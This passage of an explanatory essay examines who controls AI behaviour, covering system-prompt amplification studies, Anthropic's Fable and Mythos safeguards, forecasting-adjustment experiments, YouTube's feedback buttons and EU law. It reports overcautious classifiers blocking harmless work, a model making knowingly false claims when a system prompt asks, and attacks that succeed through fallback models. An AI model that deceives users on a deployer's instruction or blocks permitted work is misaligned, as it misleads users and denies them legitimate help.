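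The last column shows what access to the logits adds. Dong and colleagues ran each model with two system prompts at once, the one they wanted it to follow and a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of logits:

new logits = z<sub>sys</sub> + α(z<sub>sys</sub> − z<sub>def</sub>)

Here z<sub>sys</sub> are the logits with the wanted prompt, z<sub>def</sub> are those with the default, and α (alpha) is the strength of the amplification. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and with the default prompt the right one has a logit of 5 and the wrong one a logit of 1. The weak-student prompt moves these in the intended direction, to 4 and 2, but the right answer still has a probability of 88 per cent. With α at 1, both logits become 3 and that probability falls to 50 per cent. With α at 2, the logits become 2 and 4, and it falls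 to 12 per cent.

The researchers thus made a new setting from something already in the model. The table shows the results with α at 2. The method needs the model's logits, so the researchers used only downloadable models, and a business using a hosted model would need the builder to offer such a setting. The method can also make results worse. With α at 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as a strong student fell from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent.

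In a second test, closer to the bank's problem, Dong and colleagues told the models to answer questions on only one subject, such as medicine, and to refuse all others. With an ordinary system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99 per cent of the questions on its subject, but refused only 18 per cent of the others and about 1 per cent of off-topic questions designed to get past the restriction. With α at 1, these refusal rates rose to 61 and 15 per cent, but the model answered only 73 per cent of the questions on its subject. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models in Dong and colleagues' own results, although they write that it stayed stable or even increased.

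The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024, and newer hosted models may be much better at following system prompts that tell them to keep to one subject. Even so, a deployer should not assume that such a prompt will be enough.

### When prompts move answers strongly

Models are much easier to steer on matters of opinion. In another test, Dong and colleagues used system prompts containing statements about a persona's personality, politics or ethics. On a steerability scale from 0 to 1, the five models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 with one statement and no amplification, and between 0.85 and 0.93 with five statements. Even the Qwen models, which could hardly be made to fail at mathematics, readily adopted new opinions. The researchers' explanation is that models need stronger steering to act directly against their training. Arguing for a different view mostly doesn't require this, whereas giving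 a wrong answer does.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) examined models' support for government restrictions on rights. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, and translated them to make 1,152 in eight languages. Eleven models wrote a paragraph on each scenario, and another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers also compared results without a system prompt to results with one telling the model that it was a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. These prompts substantially shifted the ratings.

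The language of the question also acted as a setting, though few people would think of it as one. For the same scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had an average rating of 2.82 in Spanish (slight disapproval) and 4.6 in Hindi (strong support). The exact ratings are uncertain, because two people who rated a sample of 100 answers agreed exactly on only 56 per cent, though they were within one point of each other on 95 per cent. A deployer that tests its assistant only in English could still miss a difference of this size.

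Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show that prompts can make a recent model behave better or worse. The model handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. A deployer that connects to the model directly may need to write similar instructions itself. But Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to make claims it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt, if it judged the harm to be low. This gives the deployer more control at the user's expense, because a customer who cannot see the bank's prompt cannot know that the bank asked for a false answer.

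### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the system card confirms that their weights are identical. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations Anthropic has approved can use it. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported at the time that all the approved organisations were in the United States.

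Fable's filters are classifiers, separate programs that look for high-risk requests. Anthropic's chat service automatically passes flagged requests to a less capable model. A developer who connects directly gets a refusal that names the policy area, and can have either of two older models, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answer instead. A deployer can therefore decide what happens after a block, but cannot change what the filters block.

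Catching more dangerous requests usually means stopping more harmless ones. The sepsis alert involves a similar tradeoff, but each hospital chooses its own balance for the alert, while Anthropic chooses one for all users of Fable.

Anthropic's reason is that a misused model could harm other people. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, warns that people could use such a model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. The system card for version 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company presents the filters as necessary for general access, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, credits Fable's safeguards with making it possible to offer the model to all users.

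This is a strong argument for leaving the choice to the builder. A hospital that sets a bad threshold harms its own patients and will probably find out. If deployers could turn off a filter against weapons development, most would do no harm, but a single careless or malicious one could injure thousands of strangers. The argument also applies to downloadable weights. Anyone who had Fable's weights would also have Mythos, because the two differ only outside the weights.

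### Objections to the builder's choice

The most obvious objection to the filters is that they stop legitimate work, and Anthropic admits that they do. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, and it expected the filters to keep blocking some harmless requests. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had made a similar admission about Fable 5 and argued that only this much caution could justify a wide release. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes Fable 5 as limiting users "in an unprecedented way".

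Cyber safeguards can also worsen a model's performance on work unrelated to security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer writing as paddo (2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results showing that the safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points. The lost points came from tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model that takes over after a block. Safeguards against misuse can therefore pass a user's work to a model that is easier for attackers to manipulate.

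Users also can't always tell when a filter has acted. According to paddo, many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent in July 2026. An outside testing company found within a day that the weights had not changed, and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users had noticed the worse answers but blamed the model instead of the classifier.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that the biology filters for Fable 5.1 flagged 85 per cent fewer harmless medical questions than the original filters for Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 per cent and biology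 blocks down about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.

If that is true, more than half of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety, which supports the critics. It also shows that a builder can improve a filter for every user at once, as Beta Bionics could with a new version of its dosing software. But deployers could not have made the change themselves. They also have no practical way to check the claim about robustness, because they can count how many of their own harmless requests the filters block but not how many dangerous requests from other people get through.

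Approved access partly resolves the objection, since a security company or a biology laboratory can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic has recently expanded both of its verification programmes. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and an organisation whose work only occasionally resembles cybersecurity may not think applying is worth the trouble.

### What a deployer can check when the model changes

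Builders replace language models much more often than Epic replaced its sepsis model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Developers specify a version in each request, so the bank can choose when to switch as long as the builder keeps the old version running. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already labels the June model "Legacy".

Anthropic's guide for developers lists seven ways in which Fable 5.1 behaves differently from Fable 5 even when deployers don't change their own code. Fable 5.1 uses fewer lists and headings, for example, and when it summarises documents it is more likely to copy passages without marking them as quotations. At the bank, a summary of a customer's complaint might mix the customer's words with the model's. The guide suggests a prompt change for each difference and advises deployers to rerun their own tests.

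To do this, the bank could put a fixed set of questions to both versions and compare the replies with answers its staff have approved. The set has to be fairly large to reveal rare faults. If the new version makes a certain mistake in 1 per cent of conversations, a test of 100 conversations has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance. The bank cannot lower the temperature to make the answers more consistent, so it should also ask each question several times.

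The bank can detect other changes by logging everyday use, including which model answered each request, how often the filters refused one and which policy area the filters named. It should also check what a fallback model receives. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cannot read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced earlier in a conversation, so Anthropic's system removes it before they answer, and reports the removal only if the developer has asked it to. A customer could then get a reply from a less capable model that also lacks part of the earlier work.

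A builder can change the filters around a model without changing the model's version name. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 when it updated the biology safeguards to reduce false positives. The company announced that change, but a deployer could detect an unannounced one only by repeating its own tests regularly.

A business can also lose access to a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and later restored it, which paddo attributes to an export ban. A business that depended on it could not have restored access with any prompt or setting, but it could have switched if it had a second model ready. A business that runs downloaded weights does not have this problem. If the bank uses a hosted model, it has to run its test questions and save the answers before the provider retires the old version, because otherwise it will have nothing to compare the new version with.

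## Experiments on giving people a small adjustment

In psychology experiments, people were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. A developer who sets a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 may feel in control of the model until someone tests the setting and finds that it has no effect.

### The first experiment

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for ways to get people to use models that forecast better than they do. They had previously found that people often abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. They suspected that people would tolerate an imperfect model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong.

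In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model that analysts had built from the same nine facts about thousands of students. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

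One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked. A fourth group did not have to choose, and saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they wanted.

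Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast and 73 per cent when they could replace half of them.

The three groups that could change the model's forecasts also made smaller errors, on average, than the group that could not, and earned larger bonuses. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, because the people who could not change its forecasts were no worse at forecasting on their own. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average.

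### Greater acceptance without greater accuracy

The research exists in two versions that number the studies differently. An earlier working paper describes four studies, while the 2018 *Management Science* article describes three. The study that varied the size of the adjustment is Study 3 in the working paper and Study 2 in the published article. The working paper's Study 2, on airline passengers, does not appear in the article's main text.

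| Task | People | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could adjust every forecast | Chose it when they could replace 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) | Not tested |

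In the airline study, people ranked American states by their number of departing passengers, with help from a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Letting people replace 10 forecasts raised acceptance of the model by 30 percentage points but did not improve accuracy. People who replaced forecasts often moved them far from the model's. People who could instead adjust each forecast by up to 5 ranks did slightly better than people who could not change the model, though the difference could be due to chance.

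### How small the adjustment can be

The online study of test scores compared limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Acceptance hardly differed between them, and all three groups made smaller errors than the group that could not change the model.

A limit of 2 percentiles gives people very little control. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even someone who knew every student's true result could reduce the average error only to 15.5 at best. With a limit of 10, the same person could reduce it to as little as 7.5, but acceptance was only 3 percentage points higher with the larger limit. People with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

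Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might have chosen to use the model if adjustments had been limited to 1 percentile, and that more might have done so with a limit of 20. They also did not test an adjustment that had no effect.

A similar effect occurs when the forecasts come from another person. In a further study of 2,014 people, permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of a model's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent and acceptance of another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

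### The case for a small adjustment

Letting people make a small adjustment can improve decisions by getting them to use a model that forecasts better than they do. In the last study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they were, and then chose a method for ten more. The table gives the average errors in this second round.

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
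|---|---|
| The model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Their own forecasts, without the model | 24.5 |

More careful people may have chosen different methods from less careful ones, which could explain part of these differences. But the researchers offered each participant either limited or free adjustment, so participants could not choose between them. Those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

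A rough calculation shows how greater acceptance of a model can improve accuracy. Suppose that people are off by an average of 24.5 percentiles without the model and 18.2 with it. If 32 per cent of them use the model, the average error is about 22.5. If 76 per cent use it, the average error falls to about 19.7, even if their adjustments don't improve the forecasts.

An organisation could get a similar benefit by making everyone use the model unchanged. In the first round, people who had to use the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely, but were less satisfied with the method. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees in this position may push for a change. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom.

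### Why acceptance does not show control

These results also mean that an organisation cannot treat acceptance as evidence that users have real control. A company that wanted people to accept its model could add a slider that lets them change the model's output by up to 2 points, and expect nearly the same increase in acceptance as if the limit were 10. If the company then reported that most users were happy to work with the model, that would be almost no evidence that they could correct it.

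A little control may also raise people's opinion of the model. In the last study, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts had more confidence in the model, relative to their own judgement, than people who had not. For the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had used it unchanged in the first round. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet learned how hard the task was.

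The working paper also claims that control makes people more forgiving of a model's errors, which would be worrying in someone whose job is to notice them. After learning how far off their forecasts had been, only the people who could not adjust the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident. But the published article leaves this result out of its main text because participants had also read about two other methods before the second rating, so the researchers could not tell whether the errors or the new options had changed the ratings.

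### What the experiments did not test

None of these studies tested whether people could detect a faulty model. The models worked as their builders intended, and the researchers told participants the average error in advance. Participants had no facts about the students that the model lacked. They did not learn the true result after each forecast, so they could not discover from experience that the model was wrong about a particular kind of student.

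To test this, researchers would have to build a fault into the model. Suppose it underestimated every student from one region by 30 percentiles, and a participant noticed. If she could replace the forecasts for up to 10 students, she could correct those forecasts completely. If she could adjust forecasts by at most 10 percentiles, she could correct only a third of the error in each, and with a limit of 2 percentiles, only a fifteenth. Tight limits keep people from fixing very bad forecasts as well as from spoiling good ones.

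This matters outside the laboratory, where people often know things that a model does not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to a model's forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A judge who knows why a defendant missed a hearing may also need to depart far from the score.

Some evidence suggests that people can recognise a poor model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research in which people who chose among several forecasting models did not always pick the best one, but were often good at avoiding the worst. It also mentions case studies of managers who found and corrected poor statistical forecasts. Recognising a poor model is easier in one respect when there are several, because people can compare their forecasts. The participants in the test-score studies had only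 one model, as do most nurses, judges and loan officers.

The participants were also mostly young people in a university laboratory or paid workers online, and they had a few dollars at stake. They had never used the model before and, unlike the Patriot crew, did not have to decide within a minute. Dietvorst and colleagues say that a study of professional forecasters would be especially useful.

### Later experiments

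Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and a preregistered plan. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Their model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. When people could not change its predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, and when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent did. This increase of about 23 percentage points is almost the same as in the earlier online study of test scores.

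Accuracy improved too. The average error was 128 bicycles among people who could not change the model, 110 among those who could adjust it by up to 50, and 100 among those who could use it freely. All three errors were larger than the model's own average of about 80, partly because some people refused to use it.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of the participants graphs of how each fact, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. This barely changed how many people chose the model (63.9 per cent with the graphs and 60.2 per cent without). People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. The study therefore leaves open whether transparency helps, and it did not test whether the graphs would help anyone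 find a fault.

The researchers report that 68 participants made more accurate predictions than the model, and that 67 of them had seen its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can identify and correct a model's shortcomings, but the evidence is weak. About 165 people could both see and change the predictions, so even if this group included all 67, only about 40 per cent of them did better than the model. People who made small changes at random would also beat it fairly often.

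So far, the effect on acceptance has held up better than the effect on accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). According to its full title, human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. The drop in accuracy fits the finding that people who freely adjusted the test-score model made larger errors than people who left it alone.

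### YouTube's feedback buttons

Recommendations account for 70 per cent of what people watch on YouTube, according to MIT Technology Review (2022). YouTube's help pages, as quoted by Fortune (2022), said there were "several ways to influence these recommendations", such as removing videos from the watch history. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of the buttons YouTube provides for this and published the results in 2022.

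In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to a group and, for most of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of the groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as a dislike, while in a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla analysed data from December 2021 to June 2022 for 22,722 people, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video.

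Mozilla then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated the similarity of the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented, based on the assistants' judgments.

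| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

All four controls had some effect, but each prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the controls worked better on YouTube's homepage than in the sidebar next to a video. In the control group, about 23 in every 1,000 recommendations were bad. If the percentages in the table applied to all recommendations, "Not interested" would remove two or three of these 23, and "Don't recommend channel" would remove about ten.

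A user could hardly notice two or three fewer bad recommendations per 1,000, because the number would typically vary by about five between one set of 1,000 and the next even if nothing changed. Mozilla could measure the effect only because it had a control group and thousands of volunteers. In its survey of more than 2,700 people, many felt that the controls made no difference. Mozilla says they were right, but its experiment shows that the controls had an effect too small for most people to notice.

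Weak controls frustrated YouTube's users but satisfied participants in the forecasting studies, perhaps because only the participants could see what their changes did. Someone who changes a forecast from 60 to 62 sees the new number immediately, whereas someone who presses "Not interested" sees only more recommendations and cannot tell what would have appeared otherwise. The two groups also wanted different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

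### YouTube's response and a later audit

YouTube rejected Mozilla's findings. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a spokesperson also said that the tools apply to a particular video or channel and that the researchers had misunderstood how they work.

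This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure. A person who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news about the war, and Mozilla admits that one click need not block a whole topic for ever. "Don't recommend channel" did fairly well, judged by its name, as recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent of the total, though they should perhaps have stopped completely. But YouTube's answer also confirms that the limit is a built-in assumption, and users have no button to stop all videos on a topic.

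Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers were not typical YouTube users, so the size of the effects for other users is uncertain. This does not undermine the comparison between the groups, because the extension assigned people to them at random.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), a later audit, found one of the buttons more effective. Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single control to get rid of it. "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's study, worked best and removed an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

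The two studies measured different things. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had no other interests, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and otherwise used YouTube normally. The button may therefore have quite a strong effect when used persistently but a weak one when used occasionally. Of the 300 American users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44 per cent did not know that the button existed.

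### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, includes two articles about recommendation systems. Article 27 applies to online platforms, except those run by small businesses. Platforms must explain the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These are the criteria that matter most in deciding what people see. Platforms must also explain why some criteria count for more than others, and describe any options users have to change or influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering what people see must let them switch at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from where the recommendations appear.

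Article 38 also requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube) to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. A platform could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos.

An ineffective control could go undetected under either article. Article 27 requires a platform to describe its options but not to measure or publish how well they work. A platform could truthfully write that pressing "Not interested" influences recommendations, whether the button removes 11 per cent of unwanted videos or 88 per cent. It could also argue that the button is not an option under Article 27, because it gives the system more information about the user without changing the criteria.

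Article 38 gives users a stronger control, and they can see its effect by switching it on and comparing the results. But this control replaces the personalised system instead of making that system easier to correct. A list of whatever is popular does not help someone who wants personal recommendations without videos about extreme diets.

Mozilla called the Act's transparency rules "the bare minimum" and wanted platforms to explain what each button does. It suggested telling users that "Don't recommend channel" will reliably reduce recommendations from that channel, but that similar channels may still appear. A platform would need to test the button before it could honestly say this.

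Other parts of the Act may do more to expose weak controls. Very large platforms must pay for yearly independent audits of their compliance with the Act and give approved researchers access to data for studying certain serious risks. Mozilla noted in 2022 that YouTube's newly announced research tool would not include data on what the service recommended to people or what they watched, which Mozilla's own study had needed. YouTube could repeat Mozilla's experiment on its own users without a browser extension, but Articles 27 and 38 do not require it to do so or to publish the results.

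## EU law on who answers for built-in choices

YouTube can comply with the Digital Services Act even if a button does very little, as long as it describes the button accurately. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. It requires the builders of these systems, whom it calls providers, to make effective human oversight possible, and it gives deployers separate duties. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot.

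### What providers and deployers must do

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the text on RGPD's *Article 13* page. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and any known circumstances that could make it risky. They need to describe the training data only where appropriate.

Article 14 is about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, its online edition of the text, lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do:

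- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first three mostly concern epistemic access and the last two causal power. But that power covers only individual outputs and the system's operation. Article 14 does not require providers to offer settings or to let deployers correct built-in assumptions, such as how the outcome is defined.

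Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which the table compares with the provider's.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examines the training data for gaps and bias | Checks that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Information | Writes the instructions and a technical file | Follows the instructions and tells people that the system helps decide about them |
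| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Appoints people with the necessary training, authority and support |
| Testing | Assesses the system before sale | Monitors the system in use |
| Faults | Corrects or withdraws the system | Reports serious risks and suspends use |

Authorities can fine either party up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

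### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

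artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products that already come under EU safety law. On 23 November 2026, the Commission's online edition still used the text of 27 July, so there appears to have been no later amendment by then.

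Official guidance on the rules is also incomplete. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies and on what counts as a "substantial modification" of a system. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Employers may therefore have to interpret much of Article 25 themselves.

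### An employer changes its hiring threshold

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The software company decided that the score would predict whether a new employee stays for at least a year. The chain invites everyone who scores at least 60 to an interview. It then gets more applications than it can handle and raises the threshold to 75.

The chain normally remains a deployer, and the software company remains the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. If the company instructs customers to choose their own threshold, it has foreseen that change.

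The new threshold can still lower women's selection rate relative to men's, even though the model and its scores are the same. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. A threshold of 60 selects 100 men and 84 women, and a threshold of 75 selects 40 men and 28 women. The women's selection rate falls from 84 to 70 per cent of the men's.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a similar example. A provider states that its hiring system will select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. In one round, the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the person overseeing the system does not have to accept the provider's measure of fairness and should apply EU discrimination law instead. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would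 remove the difference, so the figure alone is weak evidence of discrimination. The supermarket's figures are stronger evidence, and the supermarket cannot dismiss them just because the software company assessed the program.

The law is less clear if the company tested thresholds only from 50 to 70 but its slider goes up to 100. Setting the threshold to 75 might then be an unforeseen change that affects compliance, which could in theory make the supermarket a provider. The definition refers to "a change to an AI system" but does not specify whether changing a setting counts. The software company could avoid the question by limiting the slider to the range it has tested, as Beta Bionics did with the iLet's three glucose targets.

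### The employer retrains the model

A year later, the chain refits the learned weights to its own staff records. It does not change the outcome definition or which facts count towards the score. This retraining has three possible legal results.

Retraining is not a substantial modification if the company planned for customers to do it and covered it in its original assessment. Epic, for example, would expect hospitals to refit its sepsis model. In that case the company remains the provider. If the company did not plan for the retraining, the chain becomes the provider if the retraining affects compliance and otherwise remains a deployer.

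Someone has to test the retrained model to distinguish the last two cases, but the definition doesn't specify who. It also doesn't specify how large an effect must be or whether an improvement counts, even though retraining will nearly always change accuracy at least slightly for some group of applicants.

Once the chain is the provider, it must meet the duties in Article 16. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists many of them, including a conformity assessment, a formal declaration that the system complies, registration and the correction of faults. The software company is no longer the provider of that system, but the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended by the Omnibus, requires it to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. The company may still protect its trade secrets.

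This rule is reasonable, because the company's tests no longer apply to the retrained model, but it can discourage repairs. Suppose the chain's analysts find that the program underrates applicants who have taken time off to raise children. The company remains responsible for the model's design if the chain leaves it alone, but if the chain retrains the model to correct the fault, the chain may become responsible for the whole system, including an outcome definition it neither chose nor changed. The chain might therefore prefer to report the fault and wait for a new version.

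### The employer changes the purpose

Finally, the chain uses the scores to decide which employees to promote. Promotion is also a high-risk use under Annex III, and *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. But the software company designed and assessed the program only for hiring.

Article 25's rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so it does not apply to the hiring program. The chain could still become the provider under the rule on substantial modifications, because a change of intended purpose can count as one. But that rule requires a change to the system, and it is uncertain whether running the same program on a different list of people changes the system. Either way, the chain has probably broken the deployer's duty to follow the instructions.

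The result is clearer if the chain starts with a general-purpose chatbot and a manager writes a system prompt telling it to read applications and rank the applicants. A system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk, which makes the chain its provider, even though the prompt may have taken only an afternoon to write and required no retraining.

| What the chain does | Its likely role | What remains uncertain |
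|---|---|---|
| Moves the threshold within the tested range | Deployer | Little |
| Moves it outside that range | Probably deployer | Whether a setting can be a substantial modification |
| Retrains the model as the provider planned | Deployer | Little, if the provider's assessment covered it |
| Retrains it in another way | Provider, if this affects compliance | Who tests this, and how large the effect must be |
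| Uses hiring scores for promotions | Possibly provider | Whether a new use alone changes the system |
| Uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | Provider | How much help it can get from the chatbot's builder |

The last row is uncertain because Article 25 doesn't require a builder to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Other articles still require builders of general-purpose models to give some documentation to businesses that build systems on those models.

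A deployer can become a provider without changing the system. If the supermarket puts its own name or trademark on the hiring program, Article 25 treats the supermarket as the provider, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to deliver their systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, who examined this requirement, write that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law.

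Providers control only some of the causes of automation bias. A software company can design a clear screen and write a warning, but it cannot stop a supermarket from giving one recruiter 400 applications to check in a morning. The deployer controls workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control, since Article 26 requires them to appoint competent overseers and support them. This interpretation is sensible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

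They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. In their view, this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Like the warnings that Wisconsin judges receive with COMPAS scores, a notice wouldn't show which of the 400 scores is wrong.

A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong rejection rarely shows that a recruiter relied too much on the program, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could study the working conditions and the time recorded for each decision. Logs of the recruiter confirming all 400 recommendations in 20 minutes, or three seconds each, would be much stronger evidence than a single mistake.

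Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a provider worried about automation bias might also design its system to encourage people to reject its output. If users rejected too much of it, the deployer would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, and some applicants would lose interviews they should have had. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people already reject a model that forecasts better than they do.

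Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, though they doubt the EU would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. A supermarket could run a cheap test by inserting 20 wrong scores among real ones and counting how many its recruiters catch before anyone acts on them.

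### Do deployers have to supervise choices they cannot see?

The main criticism of this division of duties is that deployers have to supervise choices they can neither inspect nor change. The supermarket's overseer can reject any score, but she cannot make the program predict whether someone will do good work instead of whether they will stay employed for a year. She also may not know how the company chose its training data.

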